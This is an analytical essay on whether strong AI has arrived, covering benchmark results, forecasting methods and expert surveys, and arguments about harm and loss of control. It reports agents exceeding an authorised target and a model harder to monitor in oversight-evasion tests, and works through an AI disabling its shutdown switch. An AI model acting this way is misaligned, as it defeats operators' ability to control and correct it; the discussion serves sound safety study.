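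ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the program that shows the model a game and passes back its moves. The lower score is from the standard harness, which is the same for every company and lets a model keep only the notes it writes down. The higher score is from a harness that uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories. On that harness, Astra scored 96.7% even when the testers set its reasoning effort to "none". On the standard harness, it never scored above 62.7%, however much reasoning they allowed.

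News reports often compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had done the same, and explained that Sol's figure came from the standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still eight times Sol's score.

It is debatable which harness is fairer. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued in July that the common setup understated its models' abilities, and a person who lost her train of thought after every move would play badly too. ARC Prize answers that a future AGI should manage with the standard interface.

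On OpenAI's harness, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. That surprised ARC Prize, which had expected even successful machines to need more exploration than people. The foundation still declined to call Astra AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The move count also leaves out everything Astra learned in training.

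Scores in mathematics have risen even more steeply. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI. Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and corrected the collection. In September 2026 OpenAI's Astra scored 97.6% on the 43 problems in the revised Tier 4. OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has seen many of its problems, so the score on its own would deserve some suspicion.

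Results on unsolved problems make strong AI harder to dismiss. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Inc. Russia reported that Andrew Sutherland of MIT had completed a series of independent technical checks by 27 November, and that all the main ones had succeeded. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, had not yet recognised the result.

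If the proof stands, it is the kind of breakthrough that Chen and colleagues put in their superhuman tier nine months earlier. But a mathematician worked on it with the model. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies for that month's results generally.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task can be before a model becomes unreliable. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for each. It then fits a curve of the form

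P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs and b describes how steeply success falls off on longer tasks. At t = h the chance of success is one half, so h is called the model's 50% time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported at least 16 hours in May 2026.

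The estimate is imprecise because the test suite has too few longer tasks, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. A 50% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, is also a modest standard. If the odds of success halve each time task length doubles, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds at least 80% of the time only on tasks of up to four hours. Few employers would keep someone who failed half of her two-day assignments, though a program that costs little to run can try again.

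AI developers have also reported on how their models perform in real research, rather than in tests. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading, so it is reasonable to want an outside count. Fortune (2026) reported similar limits at OpenAI, where more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and researchers delegated very little high-level planning.

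### The denial

Elon Musk responded to the Riemann announcement by declaring that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* noted that Musk named no model and offered no specific evidence. Yann LeCun replied in a post the same day, pointing out that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to what an untrained 8-year-old can do (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026).

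One reader answered that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training, and another that driverless cars are already carrying paying passengers. Neither reply fully answers the point, because the cars have had billions of hours of data. Strong AI concerns mental tasks, so a clumsy robot hand doesn't count against it, but learning an unfamiliar skill from a little practice is a very general mental task. ARC-AGI-3 suggests that models can now learn this way in simple games with fixed rules, though LeCun's examples suggest that they can't yet do so in traffic.

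Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, made a simpler complaint about Brockman and Huang. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, he said that anyone who announces AGI needs a clear definition of it and convincing evidence that the system meets that definition. Brockman's "spiritual concept" is not a clear definition.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. One of his reasons was that models do not keep learning. Training sets a model's adjustable numbers, and nothing a user tells it afterwards changes them. A program can store notes and feed them back to the model, but a human employee doesn't rely on notes alone. Karpathy was speaking before any of the 2026 results, which are more relevant to his timetable than to the models' inability to keep learning.

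The best-known survey dates from March 2025, when a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published the answers of 475 people, most of them academics. Of these, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. This is strong evidence of expert opinion at the time, and it counts against the claim that the field had long agreed on how to build AGI. It is less clear how much weight the result deserves today, because developers have since spent heavily on training models to reason through problems with checkable answers. A respondent could count that training either as scaling or as the new idea she thought was missing.

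### One model, two verdicts

Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), tried to replace argument about the word with a score. They define AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Borrowing a theory from the psychology of human intelligence, they divide this into ten abilities, among them mathematics, visual processing, working memory and storing new long-term memories. Each ability is worth 10 points, so

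score = a₁ + a₂ + … + a₁₀, with each aᵢ between 0 and 10.

GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

People who agree about what GPT-5 can do could still judge it differently, depending on the measure they use. A model like GPT-5 could satisfy the first two tiers in the Nature comment, because those tiers don't require it to remember anything the following week. On the Hendrycks scale, it scores little more than half. If that scale used the weakest ability instead of the sum, GPT-5 would score zero, but so would a person with severe amnesia whom nobody would call unintelligent.

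In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that a system's generality is also separate from its level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate, so he thinks AGI arrived with language models. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who popularized the term, tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading. Present systems don't meet a definition that requires efficient learning, but they may meet one based only on performance. Strong AI in the ability sense is defined by performance, but the performance has to extend to practically every mental task. The workflow scores and the need for human help on long tasks suggest that present systems don't yet perform that broadly.

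### Method, understanding and control at the end of 2026

Brockman claims to have the method for building strong AI. Before Astra's release he told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the debate over how far text models can go was settled, and that "it is going to go to AGI". Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the reasoning in *An Alien Mind*. He writes that, over periods of several years, AI has become more intelligent as developers have scaled it up to larger computers, and he regards new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way.

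This is a serious candidate for a method, which nobody could show in 2015, but it won't be proven until it has worked. Pachocki says current algorithms improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones, which is a reason to doubt that success in mathematics will carry over to management or teaching. New models also don't improve in every respect. The leading companies had released GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Fable 5.2 by late November, according to the Arabic-language site Elbadil. In *AI #197*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but worse in many of the ways that make a model useful.

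Almost nobody claims to understand why current AI systems work. Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed" and large training runs as experiments that sometimes surprise the people running them. He says the field has no satisfactory theory of generalisation, which would explain how a model will behave in situations unlike its training, and he doubts that researchers can find one soon without help from more powerful AI. Leon Bergen, one of the four people who wrote the Nature comment, agrees and told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

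Researchers can measure precisely how well a language model predicts text. In November OpenAI published the perplexity of its models over time and proposed it as a common measure of progress. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log p that training reduces. A value of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Perplexity is a useful gauge, but researchers can't infer from a lower value which new abilities the model has acquired.

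By the developers' own account, nobody has a reliable way to control AI models either. Pachocki describes two ways of training a model to behave well. Developers can reward actions that fit a written specification, which works in the average case but can fail in situations the training did not cover. Or they can shape the data so that the model starts out with good dispositions, but later training on very hard goals may distort them.

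There has been progress. OpenAI built a test after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the released product's safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, while Astra did so in none. But one test by the developer is weak evidence, and OpenAI acknowledged the same week that Astra was harder to monitor in evaluations of whether it could evade oversight. Pachocki himself thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

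### If the premise is partly out of date

The phrase "before anyone knows how to build it" is therefore still accurate about understanding and control, but doubtful about method, and that doubt strengthens the case for concern. Lacking a method delays the machine and keeps P(A) low. Now that there is a plausible route, anyone who puts P(A) close to zero has to explain where progress along that route will stop. Lacking control makes the machine more dangerous once it exists, which raises P(H | A), so our remaining ignorance would not be reassuring if the method arrives first.

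Worried people can also change the meaning of A partway through their argument, by using a modest definition of AGI to argue that it has arrived and a much more demanding one to argue that it will cause harm. If Chen and colleagues are right that AGI in their sense already existed in February 2026, then P(A) is 1, but such a machine has also existed for months without a catastrophe.

Pachocki avoids this problem by not relying on a threshold. He writes that an AI could become very dangerous by surpassing enough human abilities, even if it didn't match all of them. A system that can't drive a car or remember last week's conversation might still be able to break into a bank's computers. If he is right, people can learn more about a system's dangers from its specific abilities than from whether it is called strong AI. Anyone who plans to start preparing when strong AI is clearly close will also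 have to decide what counts as clear, since well-informed people already disagree about whether it is here.

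## How likely is an invention nobody knows how to make?

Researchers don't agree on what steps remain before strong AI, but a forecast can still start from cruder facts, such as how long people have been trying and how long comparable efforts have taken. An actuary does something similar when she uses only a stranger's age to estimate his chance of living another ten years. Her estimate is reasonable given how little she knows, but anyone who has seen his medical records should revise it.

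Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, took this approach to AGI, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for the same money or less. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth project, and received only yearly reports on how much effort was going into AI research and whether it had produced AGI. By the end of 2020 she would know that 64 years of research had failed to produce AGI, but she would not have heard of language models. Davidson asked how likely she should think it is that AGI will arrive by the end of 2036.

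### Laplace's rule and Davidson's repair

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace posed a similar problem about the sun. Suppose a person knows only that the sun has risen on each of the last N days. Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day, and that before any sunrises are observed, every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability of a sunrise tomorrow is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). The same answer comes from adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and taking the fraction of days on which the sun rose.

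With AI, each year of research is a trial and every trial so far has failed. After n failed years, Laplace's rule gives a chance of success next year of

1/(n + 2).

After 64 years of failure (n = 64), the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance over the next 16 years. But for 1956, when n = 0, it gives a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast, and a forecast that starts out much too optimistic is still too optimistic after 64 failures. The first-decade figure also depends on the length of a trial, rising from 91% if a trial is a year to 99% if it is a month.

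Davidson's repair is to add more imaginary failures. Let p be the first-trial probability, the chance of success one would have given the first year before it began. If p is 1/300, the record starts with one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures. After n real failures, the chance of success next year is

1/(1/p + n),

and the chance of success at some point in the next m years is

m/(1/p + n + m − 1).

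The second formula comes from multiplying the chances of failure. With p = 1/300, n = 64 and m = 16, the chance that all 16 years fail is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379,

because everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore 16/379, or about 4%. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a popular summary, mistakenly gives 4% as the first-trial probability. That would be p = 1/25, which leads to about 15% by 2036 and contradicts the summary's own table.

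The 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance by less than a fifth, from 1/300 to only 1/364, because someone who had expected a long wait would not be surprised to be still waiting. With one imaginary success, p = 1/300 means an even chance that AGI arrives within the first 299 years. The chance of AGI by 2036 falls below 1% only if p is under about 1/1,500, so a person in 1956 would have had to give AGI less than an even chance of arriving within 1,500 years. Someone could hold that opinion, but the fact that people have been promising AGI since the 1950s doesn't support it.

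Davidson chose 1/300 by looking at other kinds of difficult project. He gave most weight to technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build, and thought a cautious reading of their history implied about a 25% chance of success in a century of effort, which corresponds to p = 1/300. Famous mathematical conjectures, of which about one in 170 is solved each year, had the best data, but he considered them the least relevant. He called all these arguments fairly weak and preferred a range for p from 1/1000 to 1/100, which gives a 1.5% to 9% chance by 2036.

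### Is there such a thing as a first trial?

Researchers in 1956 worked on particular problems, and none of them had a 1-in-300 chance of stumbling on AGI by December. Their year of work was not a trial in the way a coin toss is, and if "the first trial" has no meaning, its probability has no meaning either. It also seems odd to assume that every year had the same chance, since later years built on earlier ones.

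Part of this objection can be answered, because the length of a trial doesn't affect the result when p is set this way. If a trial is a month and p is again set so that success within a century has a 25% chance, then p is about 1/3,600, the record contains 768 failed months, and the chance of success in the next 192 months is still 4.2%. The result depends instead on a judgment about how long such projects take. Davidson argued that the model can be useful even if research isn't a series of independent draws. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades they agreed with the simple model to within a factor of two.

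The rest of the objection stands, because "a 25% chance in a century" is itself a guess, and the formula mostly converts that guess into a probability for a different period.

Davidson also considered that the amount of effort changes from year to year. In one variant, a trial is a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have put in. He set p so that the estimate would match the earlier one if the field grew at 4.3% a year, the average for American research. The number of AI papers had been growing at about 11% a year, which implied more trials by 2036 and raised the estimate to 8%. In another variant, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. The price of computation had fallen by a factor of about 100 billion since 1956 and spending was rising fast, so this estimate was 15%.

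To combine the three versions, he gave them equal starting weight, reserved 10% for the possibility that AGI can never be built, and then adjusted the weights to account for the failures so far. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave chances from 1% to 18% by 2036, and from 5% to 35% by 2100.

If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, then n is 70 and m is 10 in the calendar version, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 10/379, about 2.6%. The estimate falls even though those six years produced ChatGPT and the systems that followed, because the formula takes into account only that AGI didn't appear. Davidson knew in 2021 that his method excluded evidence about how close existing systems were. He thought this made his near-term figures too high, since the systems of the day were nowhere near AGI. That is much harder to say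 now, and a reader who accepts the evidence that a plausible method exists should give a higher probability than the woman in isolation. The computing variant would also need new inputs. Davidson's cautious assumption was that the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more.

### Rutherford, Szilard and fusion power

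People who think strong AI could come suddenly often cite the history of nuclear energy. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in London and was annoyed. By his own account, he was crossing a street in Bloomsbury soon afterwards when he saw how it might be done. If a neutron could break up an atom that then released two neutrons, each of those could break up another atom, and so on. After 80 doublings there would be more than 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

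Szilard did not know which element would behave like this, and his own search failed. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the first evidence that neutrons split uranium at the end of 1938, and Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech. (The speech may not have been Rutherford's whole opinion. The historian John Jenkin has argued that he privately advised a senior British official to keep an eye on the subject.)

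The story is good evidence that a great expert can confidently dismiss a technology shortly before someone works out how to build it. It is very little evidence of how often that happens, since people remember Rutherford's remark only because it was wrong. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that controlled fusion would yield energy within two decades, but no power station runs on it yet. In 1984 the American health secretary Margaret Heckler hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Several vaccines have since failed in large trials, and none is on the market. The United States spent 15 years and about a billion dollars on a nuclear-powered bomber before giving up in 1961. All three goals had serious scientists and funding, and no known law of physics forbids any of them.

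The same selection affects Davidson's list of ambitious technologies, as he acknowledged. All eleven examples succeeded, with a median time to completion of 75 years, so the list can't be used to estimate how often such efforts succeed. If every comparable effort eventually succeeds, the chance of success within 75 years is about 50%, which gives 10% by 2036 in his formula. If only half ever succeed, the 75-year chance is 25% and the 2036 figure drops to 5%, and if one in five succeeds, the 2036 figure is 2%. Nobody has a complete list of the efforts that failed, so the correction is a matter of judgment. Davidson's 1/300 already includes some allowance for it.

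### The record of AI predictions

AI researchers have been making predictions since the field began. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected such predictions for *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012) and found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of the dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, whichever decade that was. That range is convenient for forecasters because it is close enough to be interesting but too far off for anyone to hold them to account. Experts' dates followed much the same pattern as non-experts', and the predictions that had already failed looked like those whose dates had not yet arrived.

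BreezyScroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* describes research from 2012 as showing that experts were no more accurate than the public about AI in the long term. If this means Armstrong and Sotala's work, it slightly overstates the finding, because most of the predicted dates had not yet passed and so could not be scored. Armstrong and Sotala did show that experts' predictions were not visibly different from those of non-experts, which is a reason to give little weight to any one person's date, even an eminent expert's.

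Forecasters have also expected some advances too late. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, a leading programmer of Go software, guessed that a machine would need about ten more years to beat a top player, but DeepMind's AlphaGo did it in 2016. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked how likely AI was to achieve a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts put the chance at about 9%, and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on other questions, put it at about 2%. AI did it in July 2025. Early enthusiasts expected general ability much too soon, while more recent forecasters have often expected particular results too late. This record justifies wide uncertainty, but it doesn't justify moving every predicted date later.

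### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The largest regular survey comes from the research project AI Impacts, which published *AI Impacts' notice, Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in September 2026.

The 1,580 respondents had all published at leading AI venues. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, reports that they answered in December 2024, only 10% of the researchers invited replied, and staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gives 2061 for the 2016 survey and 2059 for the 2022 one, and in 2023 the date was 2047.

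When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for tasks. Those answers are inconsistent, because an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found the same inconsistency in the 2023 answers, with 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Respondents evidently don't base their dates on a settled picture of the future. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the two questions and quoting a range instead of a single median year, with a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

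In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel a more exact question. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If so, the expert gave even odds that it would happen by 2050, and the superforecasters by 2047. Without that condition, the expert's chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%, which is half of 80%.

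Predicting what a panel will agree on is also different from predicting what machines will do. The Forecasting Research Institute confused the two in an earlier report. Experts had estimated that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had come closest to a "rapid progress" scenario, and the institute presented that figure as the probability of the scenario. It corrected the report after readers of its *Introducing LEAP* caught the mistake.

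Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has two questions about when general AI will arrive. One is about "weakly general" AI, which has to pass a few fixed tests, including a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The other is about the first general AI system, which must also assemble a model car from its instructions. Much the same people answer both questions, and in July 2026 their median forecasts were August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the general system.

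The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. A few months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the group's dates slightly earlier again. The group's November update, listed in the references of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", referring to a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems. These forecasts are at least responsive to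 evidence, but they have moved by years within months, so no single date is a sound basis for planning.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Middle date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, tasks | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines can take over every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms 90% of professionals in non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
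| Metaculus, weakly general | One system passes a few fixed tests | 2028 |
| Metaculus, general | One system passes harder tests and assembles a model car | 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo | A company would sooner lose its engineers than its AI coding tools | 2028 |

Much of this spread comes from differing definitions. Two questions in the AI Impacts survey alone gave dates 56 years apart. In a small October poll by the publication Cybernews, 22% of the 103 researchers said AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Yet 52% said it would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must believe both that a breakthrough is necessary and that AGI is here or no more than five years away.

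But some of the disagreement is about how fast AI will improve. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, as METR measures them. When the survey opened, models had reached that success rate on tasks of 1.5 hours. At METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, they would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert 2030, so the experts either expected a slowdown or allowed for one. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, about what the experts had predicted for the end of the year.

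Newer evidence is mixed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes a METR investigation at Anthropic, which found AI capabilities improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a margin of error from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam responds to such forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than the AI Futures Project's original scenario or METR's trend implied. Naam thinks benchmarks favour tasks with a clear right answer, which most work lacks. This is a strong reason not to forecast dates directly from benchmarks,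 though employees may also give better models harder work, which would hide some of the improvement.

Premise 2 of the case for concern requires only a non-negligible chance of AGI, not agreement on a date. Davidson's most sceptical inputs, which include a 20% starting chance that AGI is impossible, still give a 5% chance of AGI by 2100, and the professional forecasters of 2026 put the chance far higher. A critic who calls the chance negligible needs a reason to put it below 5%, and the poor record of past forecasts is not such a reason.

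## What harm could strong AI do?

A 5% chance of strong AI is worrying only if the machine could do harm, and premise 3 of the case is that its effects could be very bad. Most of the harms on Tilli's list could come from a machine that did exactly what somebody wanted. Loss of control is an exception, because the machine would be doing something nobody wanted and people couldn't stop it.

### Harm from obedient machines

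A machine that can do every mental task puts a ceiling on pay. If it does an accountant's work for £5 an hour, no employer has a reason to pay a person more than that for the same work. Economists point out that people can still find work when machines are better at everything, provided there are too few machines to go round. But nothing guarantees that such work would pay enough to live on. (What AI has done to jobs so far is a separate question.)

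The same mechanism could cause extreme inequality. Wages and salaries make up about half or more of national income in most rich countries, and they are spread far more evenly than company ownership. If machines did the work, most of that income would go to the machines' owners unless governments redistributed it.

Strong AI could also concentrate power in fewer people. Even a dictator needs soldiers, police and clerks, and they can refuse orders. The coup in Moscow in August 1991 failed partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament. A ruler whose surveillance, administration and weapons ran on strong AI would depend much less on other people's cooperation.

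People could also misuse strong AI. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, and in 1995 it killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground. Its earlier attempts to spread anthrax hurt nobody because the cult made basic mistakes. A machine with expert knowledge could correct such mistakes for anyone who got past its safeguards.

All of these harms grow as AI becomes more capable, and a system well short of strong AI could cause each of them to some degree. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, argue that misuse and arms races are familiar from other technologies, such as nuclear weapons. They consider the control problem new because no earlier weapon could pursue its own aims.

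### The control argument from Turing to Bostrom

A United Nations scientific panel describes loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The worry is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In 1951 Alan Turing said that thinking machines would probably soon surpass people, since they would not die and could become smarter by talking to one another. He said we should therefore expect them to "take control" at some stage. He gave little argument for that last step, and a machine can be smarter than its owner and still follow instructions.

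The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a better reason in the journal *Science* in 1960. He compared automatic machines to the magic in old stories, which grants what people ask for rather than what they want. He wrote that if people can't interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Such a machine could do harm without being malicious. It wouldn't even have to be smarter than people, because it might act too fast for them to step in.

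I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codes, explained in 1965 how machines might become far more capable than us. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

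How far Good's process would go depends on whether improvements become harder to find. If each generation is 10% better at design than the one before, ability doubles about every seven generations, without limit. If the first gain is 10% but each later gain is half the previous one, ability levels off about 21% above where it started. Vold and Harris mention Yoshua Bengio's suggestion that every kind of intelligence may face a "wall-of-complexity". Such a wall would weaken Good's argument but not Wiener's, since thousands of copies of a machine no cleverer than a good engineer could still be hard to stop.

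Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and a 2012 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained why a machine with the wrong purpose might come into conflict with people instead of failing harmlessly. Omohundro argued that advanced systems would tend to protect themselves, gather resources and keep their goals unchanged unless their designers prevented it. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence, meaning that machines with very different final goals would pursue the same means. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. If he is right, a machine will not acquire good aims just by becoming more intelligent.

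Vold and Harris set out the argument in numbered premises. A machine could gain a decisive advantage over people, who might then be unable to control it. Its intelligence would not guarantee good goals, and whatever its goals were, it would probably converge on means that conflict with human interests. They conclude only that it is possible to build AI systems that threaten humanity's existence. For the argument to show that the danger is likely, instrumental convergence must predict how real systems will behave, and the best criticism of the argument is about whether it does.

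### A machine told to cure cancer

Imagine a machine whose only aim is to find a cure for cancer. Let p be its chance of success if it keeps running, and q the chance that its operators switch it off first, perhaps because its experiments alarm them. If the machine leaves the switch alone, its overall chance of finding a cure is (1 − q)p. Suppose it can instead disable the switch, which takes time and may provoke people, and so costs it a fraction c of its chance of success. Its overall chance is then (1 − c)p, and disabling the switch is the better plan whenever

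c < q.

The p has cancelled out, and the inequality doesn't refer to cancer, so a machine told to make paperclips would face the same comparison. For the machine seeking a cure, staying on matters only because it can't find one when it is off, not because it fears death. Similar reasoning applies to money, laboratories and computing power, which all raise the chance of a cure.

The result changes if the machine also cares about something else. Let v be the value it places on leaving people in charge, on a scale where the cure is worth 1. It now disables the switch only if

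(q − c)p > v.

With q = 10%, c = 2% and p = 50%, the left-hand side is 0.04, so any v above 0.04 is enough to protect the switch. Much of the dispute about control is about whether developers can make v large enough, and whether it will stay large in situations the training did not cover.

### LeCun and the drive to dominate

Yann LeCun thinks people who fear strong AI are projecting human nature onto machines. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 essay in *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. They wrote that people have this drive because they evolved as social animals competing with one another, a history machines don't share. Elsewhere LeCun has cited the orangutan, which is very intelligent but mostly solitary and, he says, has no desire to dominate anybody.

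LeCun is probably right about instincts, but the cancer machine has none. Stuart Russell made this point to him in a 2019 online debate, using the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's "dead". LeCun answered that only very incompetent engineers would build such a machine without safeguards in its objective and a way to add more when it misbehaved.

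LeCun expects engineers to set v high enough and to correct it if they don't. That is a sensible expectation for most machinery, but it makes safety depend on the engineers' competence, and the developers of today's models say they have no reliable way to control them.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued at any cost

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a more precise criticism. He separates three claims that people often run together:

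1. Power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. They would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad objects that the usual arguments show that power is useful, but their conclusion requires agents that pursue it in ways that cause catastrophe. Very few people who hope for a pay rise want to rule the world. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

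He also examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), who tried to give instrumental convergence a mathematical basis. In a simple case, an agent can either shut down or stay on and settle permanently in state A or state B. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of the six ways to assign three different rewards to these outcomes, so an agent that cares about the long run does best to stay on in the other four. With 99 alternatives to shutdown, it does best to stay on in 99% of cases.

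Thorstad replies that training does not assign values at random. A decent person is unlikely to harm an old lady, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her across the street. The count is also easy to manipulate. If designers replaced shutdown with a large network of harmless states where the agent could only count sheep and could never leave, the same theorem would imply that most agents tend to enter that network.

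This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the mathematics proves that AI will seek power, but it is less effective against a more modest argument. Carlsmith, who had earlier estimated the brain's computing power, claimed in a 2021 report only that some misaligned systems would seek power in damaging ways. If companies run millions of agents, a rare failure can still happen often. Thorstad can fairly respond that somebody then has to show how rare such failures are and how much damage they could do.

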